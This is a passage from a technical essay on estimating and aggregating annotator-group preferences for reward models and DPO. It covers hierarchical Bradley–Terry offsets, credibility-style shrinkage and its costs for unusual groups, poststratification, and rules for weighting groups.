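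*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (2024) uses empirical Bayes intervals with 95% coverage on average across groups. Such intervals could miss the true value for one unusual group most of the time and still meet that target.

### A normal prior on group offsets

So far the quantity of interest has been one rate per group, but a reward model has to score any response to any prompt. The hierarchical version gives each group a score equal to a shared score plus an offset. A constant offset would cancel from every comparison, so the offset must depend on the response. In the simplest case it applies to one feature, such as caution:

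score for group g = r(response) + δ_g × (1 if the response is cautious, 0 if not).

The prior says that the offsets δ_g follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², now measured in squared score units. To fit the model, multiply the Bradley–Terry probability of every label by the prior density of every offset, and take minus the logarithm. A normal density is proportional to exp(−δ²/2τ²), so it contributes δ²/2τ², and the training loss becomes

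loss = −Σ log σ(Δr + δ_g × d) + Σ δ_g²/(2τ²).

The first sum runs over labels and the second over groups. Here σ is the logistic function, and Δr is the shared score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The number d is 1 if only the chosen response is cautious, −1 if only the rejected one is, and 0 otherwise. Minimising this loss finds the peak of the posterior instead of its mean, but the two differ little here.

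Near a rate of 60%, a standard deviation of 10 percentage points corresponds to τ of about 0.42 in score units. Hold the shared score gap at 0.41, which gives the population's 60%. At the minimum, the pull from the group's labels equals the pull from the penalty:

n × (observed rate − fitted rate) = δ/τ².

With 12 labels, 75% of them cautious, δ is 0.21 and the fitted rate is 65%, as in the credibility calculation. With 120 labels at the same 75%, δ rises to 0.56 and the fitted rate to 72%. With 1,200, the fitted rate is almost 75%. The penalty for a given δ is the same at every group size, but the label term grows with n, so a larger group's offset shrinks less toward zero. Nobody has to set a weight for each group. For small offsets, the implied weight is n/(n + k) with k = 1/(p(1 − p)τ²), where p is the shared rate. Here k is 24, compared with 23 in the credibility calculation.

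This depends on summing the losses. If the training code averages the loss within each group, the label term no longer grows with n, and a group of 12 can depart from the population estimate as easily as a group of 1,200. Averaging over the whole dataset causes a milder problem, because a fixed penalty then corresponds to a smaller τ in a larger dataset. To correct for this, the developer must divide the penalty by the total number of labels.

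Minimising the same loss cannot also determine τ. As written, the loss always falls as τ grows, because a larger τ shrinks the penalty towards zero. Including the normal density's scale factor adds a log τ term for each group, but then the loss falls without limit as τ and all the offsets go to zero together. The developer can instead choose τ by testing predictions on held-out labels, or average over the possible offsets, as a full Bayesian calculation does.

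The offsets also fit into DPO, which needs no separate reward model. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) adds a term for each annotator's bias toward a chosen attribute and allows an extra offset for each known class of annotators. The bias term does not change the DPO derivation, because it is added to the score and does not affect the normalizing constant that cancels.

A language model without information about who labelled the data or who is asking provably can represent only what annotators share, not how they differ. If the developer trains with group offsets and then deploys only the shared score, the fitted offsets have no effect on users. The small group may even lose influence, because a label has less effect on the shared score when an offset already explains it. Users benefit from the blended estimate only if the system is given their group or the developer decides how to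 combine the groups' scores.

### Blending scores instead of probabilities

The penalised model blends scores instead of the two percentages blended by the credibility method. The results are close for one pair of responses, but scores work better across many pairs. For example, adding an offset of 0.69 to the score raises a rate from 60% to 75%. On a prompt where the population already prefers the cautious response 95% of the time, the same offset gives 97%, whereas adding 15 percentage points would give an impossible 110%.

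Blended probabilities may also fail to match any set of scores. Suppose a group scores three responses 4, 2 and 0, and the population is indifferent among them. Averaging their probabilities equally gives the first response a 69% chance of beating the second, the second a 69% chance of beating the third, and the first a 74% chance of beating the third. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two probabilities would imply 83% for the last. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model restricts pairwise probabilities because n items have n(n − 1)/2 of them but only n − 1 free score differences. Averaging the scores instead gives 2, 1 and 0, which avoids the inconsistency.

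### Raters, prompts and crossed traits

The single group offset can become a sum. A fuller model might use

offset = group offset + rater offset + group-by-topic offset,

with a separate variance for each part. The rater offset deals with repeat labels. When three people supply the 12 labels, the model gives the same 64% as the corrected credibility calculation. Under a normal approximation the 95% interval runs from 47% to 81%. It is only slightly wider than before because the prior already rules out most extreme values.

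The group-by-topic offset lets the model represent a group that agrees with everyone else about photosynthesis but disagrees about paying for college. The offset's variance measures how much group differences change from topic to topic, so the model doesn't have to apply a weight learned on everyday prompts to the Pell Grant question. The model can estimate this variance only if several groups have labelled several topics.

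Raters also differ in how sharply they separate good responses from bad ones. In *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025) had eight mental-health clinicians rate possible answers to 57 ambiguous questions, such as when to admit a patient, and converted 657 sets of ratings into pairwise comparisons. Their hierarchical Bradley–Terry model gives each clinician an offset and a slope that multiplies the score gap between two answers. With a gap of 1, the probability of preferring the higher-scored answer is 88% for a slope of 2 and 62% for a slope of 0.5. The researchers treat most variation between clinicians as legitimate, since some experts apply stricter criteria than others.

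Sharing information among raters seems to help. Xu and Jurgens report that in a 2018 comparison of annotation models by Paun and colleagues, partial pooling gave the best balance between flexibility and accuracy on new data. But Fang and colleagues write that many statistical foundations for models in which judges differ remain largely open.

People belong to several groups at once, by age, gender and region, for instance. Analysts of clinical trials deal with the same overlap when they ask whether a drug works differently in different subgroups. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated trials to compare one-way models, which handle one trait at a time, with a global model, which includes all the traits together and gives their offsets a common prior.

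Both models had lower mean squared error than unshrunken subgroup estimates in every scenario. The global model tended to have lower error and depend less on the choice of prior, but it had slightly more bias, and its intervals contained the true value less reliably. It also makes the stronger assumption that, before seeing the data, an offset for gender is as likely to be large as one for region. That assumption looks doubtful for preference labels on many topics. On a question about abortion, for example, a developer would expect religion to matter more than age, and could give the two traits separate variances.

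Adding an age offset to a gender offset assumes that age has the same effect for every gender. If older women's preferences differ from the sum of the two offsets, the model needs another offset for the combination. These combinations are themselves small groups, so their offsets need their own prior.

### Small-area estimation and covariates

Survey statisticians have used such models for decades to produce figures for places with few respondents, which they call small-area estimation. As Sen and colleagues explain, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot proposed the standard model in 1979 to estimate income per head in small places, with housing data and tax records as extra information. It has two levels:

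survey average yᵢ = true value θᵢ + sampling error, with known variance Dᵢ,

true value θᵢ = regression prediction + area effect, with variance A.

The estimate is again a weighted average, Zᵢ × yᵢ + (1 − Zᵢ) × prediction, with Zᵢ = A/(A + Dᵢ). The complement of credibility is now a prediction from the area's characteristics, or covariates, instead of a plain average. For preference labels, these could include a group's typical language, education or use of the product. A useful covariate makes the prediction more accurate. It also lowers A, which measures only the variation that the regression fails to explain, so the small group's estimate gives more weight to the prediction.

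Efron and Morris give an example with very unequal sample sizes and no covariates beyond an adjustment for age. Researchers tested 5,171 people in 36 cities of El Salvador for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection. The highest city was 29% above the rate expected for its age mix, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. The second-highest was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points. Shrinkage cut the first city's figure to 3.5% and the second's to 19%, which reversed their order. A ranking of user groups by raw disagreement with the majority would have the same weakness.

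### Poststratification

Annotators may not resemble the group they represent. Poststratification corrects for this by dividing the target population into cells, such as each combination of age band and region, estimating the preference in every cell, and averaging the estimates by each cell's known share of the population. Suppose that in one language group, people under 40 choose the cautious response 55% of the time and older people choose it 75% of the time. If 80% of the annotators but only half of the group's members are under 40, the annotators' plain average is about 59%, while the poststratified estimate is 65%.

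The hierarchical model contributes the second step, partial pooling, which stabilizes the cell estimates before they are reweighted. With 12 labels, some cells would be nearly empty, and their raw averages would be too noisy to use. Wolbers and colleagues do something similar for subgroups in clinical trials, averaging the model's predictions over the mix of patients in each subgroup.

The last step should average probabilities, even though the model pooled scores. If half the group prefers a response 50% of the time and the other half 98%, the response wins 74% of comparisons. Averaging the two scores first would give 87%. The population shares differ from Z because they measure how many people each cell represents, and they would stay the same if every cell's preference were known perfectly.

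Poststratification needs a record of the annotators' traits and reliable population counts for the same traits. It can't correct for other differences between the annotators and the population. If older people who take online labelling jobs have different preferences from other older people, the estimate for that cell will be wrong however the analyst weights it.

### The price of the fuller model

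With few groups, the prior on τ strongly influences the result. A common choice is a half-normal distribution, the positive half of a normal curve, with scale φ. Wolbers and colleagues show that under this prior the difference between two groups has a median of 0.52φ and a 5% chance of exceeding 3.09φ. On the score scale, φ = 0.5 means that if one group is evenly split on a response, another typically prefers or rejects it by about 56 to 44, with a 5% chance of a split beyond 82 to 18. A developer can judge whether differences of this size are plausible for a given topic. Wolbers and colleagues warn that a typical trait has two to five levels, which usually provide too little information to correct a badly chosen prior.

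The five groups whose τ² estimate was negative show how much this matters. The results in the table use a half-normal prior on τ, in percentage points, and a normal approximation for the labels.

| Prior scale for τ | Average weight on the group's own labels | Estimate for the group with 9 of 12 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 0.08 | 61.2% |
| 10 points | 0.17 | 62.5% |
| 20 points | 0.25 | 63.7% |

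None of these priors pools the groups completely, as plugging in zero would. But the weight still triples on the same data as the scale goes from 5 to 20 points. A developer with five groups should report a table like this one, because a single row would not show how much the weight depends on the choice of scale.

The other main drawback is computation. Full Bayesian analyses usually rely on Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws thousands of plausible settings of all the parameters. This is routine for a few hundred offsets but impractical for every weight of a large reward model. Some preference models are hard to compute even at a small scale. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which a judge can regard two items as incomparable, and a correlation parameter controls how closely each judge follows the shared order. The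 basic version requires counting all the full rankings that fit a partial one, which is feasible up to about 40 items, so the paper offers a faster alternative for longer lists.

One compromise for a reward model is to freeze the network and fit a small hierarchical model on top of its scores, which accounts for uncertainty in the offsets but not in the shared score. Another is to train everything with the penalised loss, which gives a single best estimate without intervals.

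How the offsets are parameterized also affects training. Ferrara and colleagues compare giving each annotator a free parameter with using a shared mean plus individual deviations. Both versions can express the same biases, but under gradient descent the mean moves m times more slowly with free parameters, where m is the number of annotators. With the 227 annotators in MultiPref, a public preference dataset, free parameters could easily leave the shared part of the bias barely corrected when training stops.

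### Bias that every annotator shares

Some quantities remain unknown no matter how many labels are collected. If every annotator favours long answers, the votes look exactly as they would if long answers were better. Ferrara and colleagues prove more generally that adding any constant c to the score of every response with some attribute, and subtracting c from every annotator's bias toward that attribute, leaves the probability of every judgement unchanged. The votes can therefore determine the differences between annotators' biases but not the average bias.

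Group offsets also can't reveal a bias that every group shares. The normal prior doesn't solve this. Its penalty is smallest when the offsets average zero, so it assigns everything the groups share to the shared score, whether that is wisdom or prejudice. Poststratification doesn't help either, since it reweights people who all have the bias.

Even for the differences between annotators, the proof assumes that a chain of shared comparisons links them all, with each comparison between a response that has the attribute and one that lacks it. PRISM does not meet this condition because no two people judged the same item. Any estimate of how its raters differ must therefore rely on the reward model to relate scores from different conversations.

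Bias that annotators share can have a large effect on the trained model. Ferrara and colleagues built a dataset in which simulated annotators favoured answers signed with certain names. After standard DPO, the model used the favoured kind of name 96% of the time, up from half. Their method holds the model to its original rate of using the attribute. It removed 81–95% of that shift, and about half of the extra length that DPO produced on MultiPref's real labels. A developer could set a different target, such as equal rates, and fit the votes equally well. Ferrara and colleagues call the choice of target normative.

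### Credibility and hierarchical Bayes compared

When estimating one rate per group from labels spread evenly over many people, credibility theory and a hierarchical Bayesian model give nearly the same answer, and the credibility estimate takes one line of arithmetic. The hierarchical model becomes worthwhile when the same raters label many items, raters belong to several groups at once, group differences vary by topic, or the developer needs scores for responses that the group has never judged.

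| | Credibility | Hierarchical Bayes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assumptions | Groups vary around a common mean with finite variances; no particular distribution | A full distribution for labels, offsets and τ |
| Inputs | Group averages, numbers of people and labels, estimates of σ² and τ² | Every label with its rater, prompt and traits; priors; population shares for poststratification |
| Outputs | A weight and an estimate for each group, with an expected squared error | A posterior distribution for every offset, and predictions for new responses and small cells |
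| Typical failures | An estimated τ² of zero erases all group differences; counting labels as people makes Z too high | The prior on τ decides the answer when groups are few; a badly shaped prior misplaces unusual groups; sampling is too slow for a large network |
| Bias shared by all annotators | Undetected | Undetected without an outside standard |

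## When blending misrepresents a group that differs

Credibility theory and hierarchical models both use weights chosen to work well on average across groups. For a group whose preferences are far from everyone else's, the blended estimate can be worse than the average of the group's own few labels. This matters because developers often record who gave each label to find such groups.

### The error for one group

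Suppose a group's true rate is a distance d from the population rate. The blended estimate gives weight Z to the group's own average, which has sampling variance V, and weight 1 − Z to a figure that is wrong for this group by d. Over repeated samples from the same group,

expected squared error = Z²V + (1 − Z)²d².

Bühlmann minimised the same expression, but with d² averaged over all groups, which gives τ². The group's own average has an expected squared error of V, so blending is better when (1 − Z)²d² is less than (1 − Z²)V. Dividing by (1 − Z)² and substituting Z = τ²/(τ² + V) gives

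d² < V × (1 + Z)/(1 − Z) = 2τ² + V.

Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Shrink Responsibly*, a review of how economists compare teachers, schools and hospitals, prove the same threshold.

In the 12-label example, τ² is 0.01 and V is 0.0192, so the limit is about 20 percentage points. With a population rate of 60%, blending helps any group whose true rate is between about 40% and 80%. A group at 90% is 30 points away. Its blended estimate averages 70%, and the expected squared error is 0.041, roughly double the 0.019 for its own average. (This uses the same V for every group. People in a group at 90% mostly agree, so its own average is more accurate than that, and blending multiplies the error by about five.)

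If true rates follow a normal distribution, about 5% of groups are beyond the limit. With more labels, the limit falls toward 14 points and the share of groups beyond it rises to about 16%, but the harm to them becomes trivial. At 1,200 labels, blending lowers the estimate for the group at 90% by only half a point.

The stated uncertainty is also wrong for unusual groups. With 12 labels and a common V, a 95% interval around the blended estimate contains the group's true rate about 99.9% of the time when that rate is 60%, but only about 21% of the time when it is 90%. *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals* (Hoff, 2022) shows that coverage can approach zero as a group gets farther from the rest. It also describes intervals that are shorter because they borrow from other groups, yet keep 95% coverage for every group. In the Minnesota radon data, standard intervals, which borrow nothing,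 were 30% wider than these on average.

### What the average guarantee requires

If all groups supply the same number of labels, blending reduces the average squared error to Z times what it would be without blending, or about a third in the 12-label example. Hull and Kolesár show that this holds for a fixed set of groups, without assuming they were drawn at random, provided the developer has good estimates of the groups' mean and variance.

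When groups have unequal numbers of labels, the guarantee needs a further condition. Either of two is enough. The first is that the groups far from the average are not also the ones with the noisiest estimates, and the second is that no group is beyond its own limit. Preference data could easily break both. Suppose nine groups have true rates of 60% and 1,200 labels each, while a tenth has a true rate of 90% and 12 labels. The mean rate is 63%, the between-group variance is 0.0081, and the tenth group gets a Z of 0.30. Even if the developer knows the mean and variance exactly, the average squared error across the ten groups is 0.0039 with blending and 0.0021 without it, and nearly all of the increase comes from the tenth group.

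Average error is also only one possible target. A developer who wanted to limit the largest expected error for any single group would not shrink the group averages at all, because the error of a group's own average doesn't grow with d. Choosing between these targets means judging how much each group should count.

### Small groups and exchangeability

The pull is (1 − Z)d, or d × k/(n + k), so it is largest for groups with few labels. If two groups both have true rates of 90%, but one has 12 labels and the other has 1,200, their blended estimates average 70% and 89%. A reader comparing these figures would conclude that the first group is much more moderate, when the groups differ only in how many labels they gave.

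Pulling small groups' estimates strongly toward the overall average is reasonable if the groups are exchangeable. Wolbers and colleagues explain exchangeability as the belief that, before anyone sees the data, a group's name doesn't help predict whether its difference from the rest will be large or small. Exchangeable groups can disagree a great deal, as long as nobody could have predicted which ones would. The assumption is plausible for income groups when the questions are about photosynthesis, but not when they are about the Pell Grant, because a developer knows beforehand which students the grant is for.

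A low number of labels can itself be a sign that a group differs. A company may recruit few annotators from a group because few people in it use the product, and they may avoid the product because they dislike its answers. Chen (2022), in *Empirical Bayes When Estimation Precision Predicts Parameters*, studies a similar problem in estimates of how often poor children from each US neighbourhood grow up to be well off. Neighbourhoods with few poor children have noisy estimates and tend to offer better prospects, so standard shrinkage pulls their estimates toward a national average that is too low for them. On a few of the measures, choosing neighbourhoods by the shrunken estimates gave worse results, on average, than choosing by the raw ones.

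A developer can check for this by regressing the groups' averages on the logarithm of their standard errors. Hull and Kolesár did so for schools in Charlotte, North Carolina. They found no clear relationship among elementary schools, but middle schools with noisier estimates had significantly lower performance. With only five groups of annotators, finding no relationship would be weak evidence that the groups are exchangeable.

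### The same dispute in clinical trials

The argument for shrinkage is that a raw average of 12 labels can misstate a group's rate just as badly. If a group's true rate is exactly 60%, there is about a one in seven chance that its observed rate will be more than 20 points off. Among twenty such groups, about three would appear to differ sharply from the population, although none do. Across groups with a normal spread of true rates, the raw average misses the true rate by more than 20 points about 15% of the time, compared with about 1% for the blended estimate.

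Medical researchers have the same argument about whether a drug works differently in some patients. Wolbers and colleagues reanalysed GALLIUM, a trial of two lymphoma treatments in 1,202 patients. The overall hazard ratio was 0.66, meaning patients on the newer treatment relapsed or died at about two-thirds the rate of the others. Among low-risk patients it was 1.17, which suggests harm, but the interval ran from 0.63 to 2.19. Six shrinkage models gave estimates between 0.68 and 0.89 for these patients, all suggesting benefit. It is unknown whether 1.17 or the shrinkage estimates are closer to the truth.

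Wolbers and colleagues simulated a drug that worked overall but not in one subgroup containing 30% of the patients. For that subgroup, shrinkage increased the typical error in the log hazard ratio from 0.20 to between 0.22 and 0.31. But it also made the subgroup easier to identify, because the subgroup with the worst estimate was the one where the drug didn't work 63–67% of the time with shrinkage and 51% without. For whichever subgroup looked worst, the typical error was 0.23–0.27 with shrinkage and 0.40 without. A developer who looks for the group that disagrees most with the majority is doing a similar search, and is likely to overestimate the disagreement without shrinkage.

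The results are less favourable when each subgroup has about as much data as the 12-label group. In *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials*, Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues (2023) simulated trials of one drug on five cancers, with 13 patients per cancer. They set every method to have a 10% false positive rate when the drug worked for none of the cancers. When it worked for only some, the standard hierarchical model had a false positive rate as high as 42%, because the cancers that responded to the drug raised the estimates for those that didn't.

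The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), nonetheless describes partial pooling as a way to stabilise estimates for subgroups such as regions, according to Healthcare Economist (2026).

### A nearer complement

The easiest remedy is often to blend the group's estimate with a different figure. If the group at 90% belongs to a language community at 80%, using the community's figure as the complement cuts d from 30 points to 10. With the same Z, the expected squared error falls from 0.041 to 0.0066.

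The nearer complement is usually estimated from fewer labels, and its noise adds (1 − Z)² times its variance to the error. If the community's rate came from 24 other people with one label each, the error would be 0.011, still well below the 0.019 for the group's own average. Deciding which community is similar is a larger problem, because 12 labels provide little evidence about that.

This choice can be made systematically with covariates, as in small-area estimation. Chen's remedy uses the precision of each estimate as the covariate, so that neighbourhoods with noisy estimates move toward the average for such neighbourhoods. In simulations based on the neighbourhood data, this captured over 90% of the possible reduction in squared error, compared with 70% on average for standard shrinkage. But it needs many neighbourhoods to learn the pattern from. Covariates also help less when groups already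 have plenty of data. For the Charlotte schools, whose own results had average weights of 0.81 and 0.94, Hull and Kolesár reduced the estimated error by only 4.5% by adding measures of popularity, intake and precision.

*Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a complement specific to each case and applies the method to win rates between pairs of language models. For annotator groups, a developer could have an AI model predict each group's choices on thousands of prompts, then use the group's few real labels to estimate the prediction's error. In the simplest version, the prediction corrected for this error gets weight A/(A + W), and the uncorrected prediction gets the rest. Here A is the variance of the true prediction errors across groups, and W is the sampling variance of the estimated error.

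This method assumes only that the prediction errors are exchangeable, not that the groups' preferences resemble one another. Exchangeability could also fail here, because an AI model that mostly imitates the majority would make its largest errors on the groups that differ most.

### Priors with heavy tails

A normal prior shrinks every deviation by the same fraction. Under a heavy-tailed prior, most groups are close to the average and a few are very far away, so small deviations shrink strongly and large ones much less. Wolbers and colleagues used one such prior, the horseshoe. In their simulation with one failing subgroup, it identified that subgroup 65% of the time, compared with 62% for a normal prior in the same model.

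A prior that allows for unusual groups helps little when labels are few. Suppose groups make the cautious choice 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5 points among 90% of groups and 22 points among the other 10%, which keeps τ² at about 0.01. If a group makes 11 cautious choices out of 12, this prior gives an estimate of 70%, and the normal prior gives 71%. If it makes 110 out of 120, the estimates are 90% and 87%, respectively. With twelve labels, the developer can't tell whether the group or the sample is unusual, so the estimate still depends mainly on how common they assumed unusual groups to be.

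Daniells and colleagues tested a related mixture, which gives each cancer a 50% prior chance of being separate from the rest. When the drug worked for four of the five cancers, the mixture had a false positive rate of 16% for the fifth. A stricter version, which pools a cancer only if another has exactly the same observed response rate, reduced this to 11%. When the drug worked for all five, the stricter version detected the effect less often than the ordinary mixture (89.8% versus 92.2% of the time, on average) but more often than separate analyses (88.0%).

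### Capping the adjustment

Efron and Morris proposed a more direct safeguard, the limited-translation rule. It shrinks estimates as usual, but never moves one by more than a set number of standard errors from the group's own average:

adjustment toward the population = the smaller of (1 − Z) × |x̄ − μ| and c × √V.

Setting c at 0.68 for the baseball data reduced the largest possible expected error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times that of the raw average, and kept 80% of the total reduction in error from blending. Roberto Clemente's estimate rose from 29% to 35%, which matched Clemente's average for the rest of the season. But the rule also limits the correction when an extreme early result is a fluke. Thurman Munson hit 18% early on and 32% afterwards, and the cap lowered Munson's estimate from 24% to 22%.

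The next table shows expected squared errors for the 12-label example. It uses the same c, which here limits the adjustment to about 9 points.

| Group's distance from the population | Own average | Bühlmann | Bühlmann with cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 0.019 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 10 points | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| 20 points | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 30 points | 0.019 | 0.041 | 0.024 |
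| Average over all groups | 0.019 | 0.007 | 0.009 |

The cap increases the average error by about 40% but removes most of the extra harm to the group 30 points away. This looks like a good trade for a developer who worries about unusual groups but can't identify them.

*Robustifying Empirical Bayes* (Koenker and Gu, 2026) connects the cap to a more general method. The analyst sets a limit on the error any group may face, relative to its own average, and then finds the estimate with the lowest average error within that limit. This is equivalent to mixing the original prior with the least favourable alternative. With a normal prior, the limited-translation rule is simpler and gives a close approximation.

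### How many more labels

All these remedies change how the developer uses 12 labels. The alternative is to collect more. Rearranging Z = n/(n + k) gives the number needed for a chosen Z:

n = k × Z/(1 − Z).

With k = 23, reaching a Z of 0.8 takes 92 labels. The average estimate for the group at 90% then rises from 70% to 84%, and its expected squared error falls from 0.041 to 0.005. The group's own average would still be about twice as accurate, but both errors are small.

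The 92 labels must come from 92 different people. If each person gives four labels, reaching a Z of 0.8 with the earlier variances takes 38 people and 152 labels. The labels must also concern questions on which the group may differ, such as paying for college.

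## How well a view is known and how much it should count

Even a developer who knew a group's preferences exactly would have to decide how far to follow them in a system that other people also use. That decision takes a second weight, separate from Z. Write s for the share that a group gets in the final average. Then

final score = sum over groups of s × [Z × group's own estimate + (1 − Z) × wider estimate].

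Suppose a group makes up 5% of users and has the same variances as in the 12-label example. If it supplies 1,200 labels instead of 12, Z rises from 0.34 to 0.98 and s stays at 0.05. A decision by the developer to count the group's interests double would change s but not Z.

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, similarly separates the reasons for listening to annotators. As evidence, a label helps the developer find out, for example, whether an answer is accurate or what a community finds offensive. As an exercise of authority, a label counts because of who gave it. Coyne thinks annotators can have such authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by them. More labels from a group therefore give better evidence about its view without strengthening its claim to be followed. Annotators may also simply apply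 the developer's own standards. InstructGPT's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators.

### Three ways to set the shares

Suppose the developer knows two groups' scores perfectly, so that Z is 1 for both. One group, 80% of users, prefers response A by 0.5. The other 20% prefer response B by 4.

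Averaging by population share gives 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.4, so B wins. This rule counts everyone equally and takes strength of preference into account. The economist John Harsanyi gave a well-known argument for rules of this kind in 1955. If individuals and society both choose consistently under uncertainty, and society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Equal weights require a further assumption. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) treats them as the natural default, because unequal weights would count some people more than others.

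Giving each group equal weight protects groups that would otherwise lose every time. Coyne notes that majority rule is easier to accept when people who lose one vote can expect to win others, but a small group may be outnumbered on every prompt where it disagrees. Equal weighting has a weakness, though, because the result depends on how the developer draws the groups. If the majority prefers A by 0.5 and the minority prefers B by 1, equal weights favour B by 0.25. If the developer splits the majority into four regional groups with identical preferences, the same rule favours A by 0.2.

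The third option is to choose the response that is best for whichever group does worst. The philosopher John Rawls argued that people who didn't know what position they would occupy in society would want its institutions to favour the worst-off. But with two responses and each group's scores centred on zero, this rule always chooses the response preferred by the group with the larger gap between its two scores, even if that group makes up only one user in a thousand. It also relies heavily on the least certain estimates, since the group with the lowest estimated score is often one with few labels.

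| Rule | Minority prefers B by 4 | Minority prefers B by 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled fit to all labels | A (wins 50.2% of comparisons) | A (wins 55.2%) |
| Average by population share | B, by 0.4 | A, by 0.2 |
| Equal weight per group | B, by 1.75 | B, by 0.25 |
| Worst-off group, scores centred on zero | B | B |

The result in the last row depends on how the scores are centred. The labels determine only differences between scores, so the developer can add 12 to both of the minority's scores and still fit the labels. In the first column, these scores become 10 for A and 14 for B. The majority is then the worst-off group whichever response wins, so the rule switches from B to A. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum gives the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the labels. This rules out the worst-off rule and Nash welfare, which multiplies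 people's utilities. A developer can still protect the worst-off group by fixing a zero point, for instance by measuring each group's gain over the current model. Algorithms that train for the worst-off group include a choice of this kind.

The theorem leaves the choice of weights open, so groups can be weighted equally or by population share. Shirali and colleagues call this choice a social and policy question, in which a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people extra weight.

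A weighted sum also needs comparable units. A gap of 4 means that members of the minority choose B 98% of the time. This shows that they choose consistently, but we need a further assumption to conclude that they care eight times as much as people with a gap of 0.5. Siththaranjan and colleagues use a Pell Grant example to show the harm of ignoring strong preferences, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

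### What pooled training does instead

Standard training follows none of these three rules. In the worked case, the majority chooses A 62.2% of the time and the minority chooses it 1.8%, so A wins 0.8 × 62.2% + 0.2 × 1.8% = 50.2% of all comparisons. The pooled fit therefore ranks A slightly above B, although B's average score is 0.4 higher.

With more than two responses, a pooled reward model ranks them by Borda count, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to DPO. Given unlimited data, DPO raises the probability of responses, relative to the starting model, in the order of their Borda counts. An equation from Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, shows why. At the best fit, every response satisfies

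observed average win rate = predicted average win rate + λ × score,

where λ sets a small penalty on large scores. Both terms on the right rise with the score, so a response with a higher observed win rate must end up with a higher score. The observed average win rate is the Borda count.

Win rates flatten out as preferences get stronger. If the minority's gap doubled from 4 to 8, the average score would favour B by 1.2 instead of 0.4, but A's win rate would fall only from 50.2% to 49.8%. That drop is enough to make B the winner here, but if the majority had preferred A slightly more strongly, A's win rate would have stayed above 50% however strongly the minority preferred B.

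Borda count and average reward often rank responses the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they do if people's departures from the average score are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, with a mild condition on its shape. Group disagreement breaks this assumption because it is large for some responses and small for others. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user. The first type scores short, medium and long summaries 0, 1 and 4, the second 4, 1 and 0, and the third 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries have the highest average score, 1.33 against 1 for medium ones. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so DPO prefers them, even though only the third type likes them best, and by only one point.

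The Borda count also depends on which responses the developer included. In another of their examples, there are two equally common types. One scores three responses 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average. It also has the highest Borda count when the third response makes up 2% of the alternatives, but at 4% the first response overtakes it. To see how common this is, they estimated scores for political groups on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking on 306 questions, and the top answer on 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking.

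Near-duplicate responses shift these frequencies by accident. In the example with three responses, adding one paraphrase for each copy of the third response would change the winner. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is vulnerable to this and propose a fit that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others. These weights apply to responses, not people, so they correct for how the developer collected the data without changing the groups' shares.

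### Why more anonymous labels don't help

No formula can recover the average score from the same labels alone. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two responses and two types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average reward without information about the annotators. Procaccia and colleagues show that the error can be arbitrarily large even with two annotators who both follow the Bradley–Terry model.

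The next table shows the problem with two invented populations. The first is the worked case, and in the second the small group prefers A and the large group prefers B.

| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% of people | Prefer A by 0.5 | Prefer B by 0.48 |
| 20% of people | Prefer B by 4 | Prefer A by 4 |
| Average score | Favours B by 0.40 | Favours A by 0.41 |
| A label favours A | 50.2% | 50.2% |
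| One person picks A twice out of two | 31.0% | 30.9% |
| One person picks A three times out of three | 19.3% | 23.4% |

If a developer collects one anonymous label per person, both populations produce the same data, however many people take part. Any method must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them.

Knowing which labels came from the same person is the least information that helps. Shirali and colleagues train a model to jointly predict two labels from one annotator. The labels can concern different prompts, because the trained model can then estimate how the same person would answer the same question twice. They use these estimates to calculate how much score gaps vary across people, and use the variance to correct DPO. In a simulation with three types of user, the correction moved DPO toward the responses with the highest average reward.

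Pairs don't always suffice. The two populations in the table differ by only 0.1 percentage points in how often one person picks A twice, because they have almost the same amount of disagreement in opposite directions. The variance correction is also close to zero when labels split evenly, so at the strength that the theory implies, A stays just ahead in the worked case. Three labels per person would separate the populations, and a few hundred such triples would be enough to show the difference. (This assumes that people answer afresh each time. Someone who remembers the question will probably repeat the answer.)

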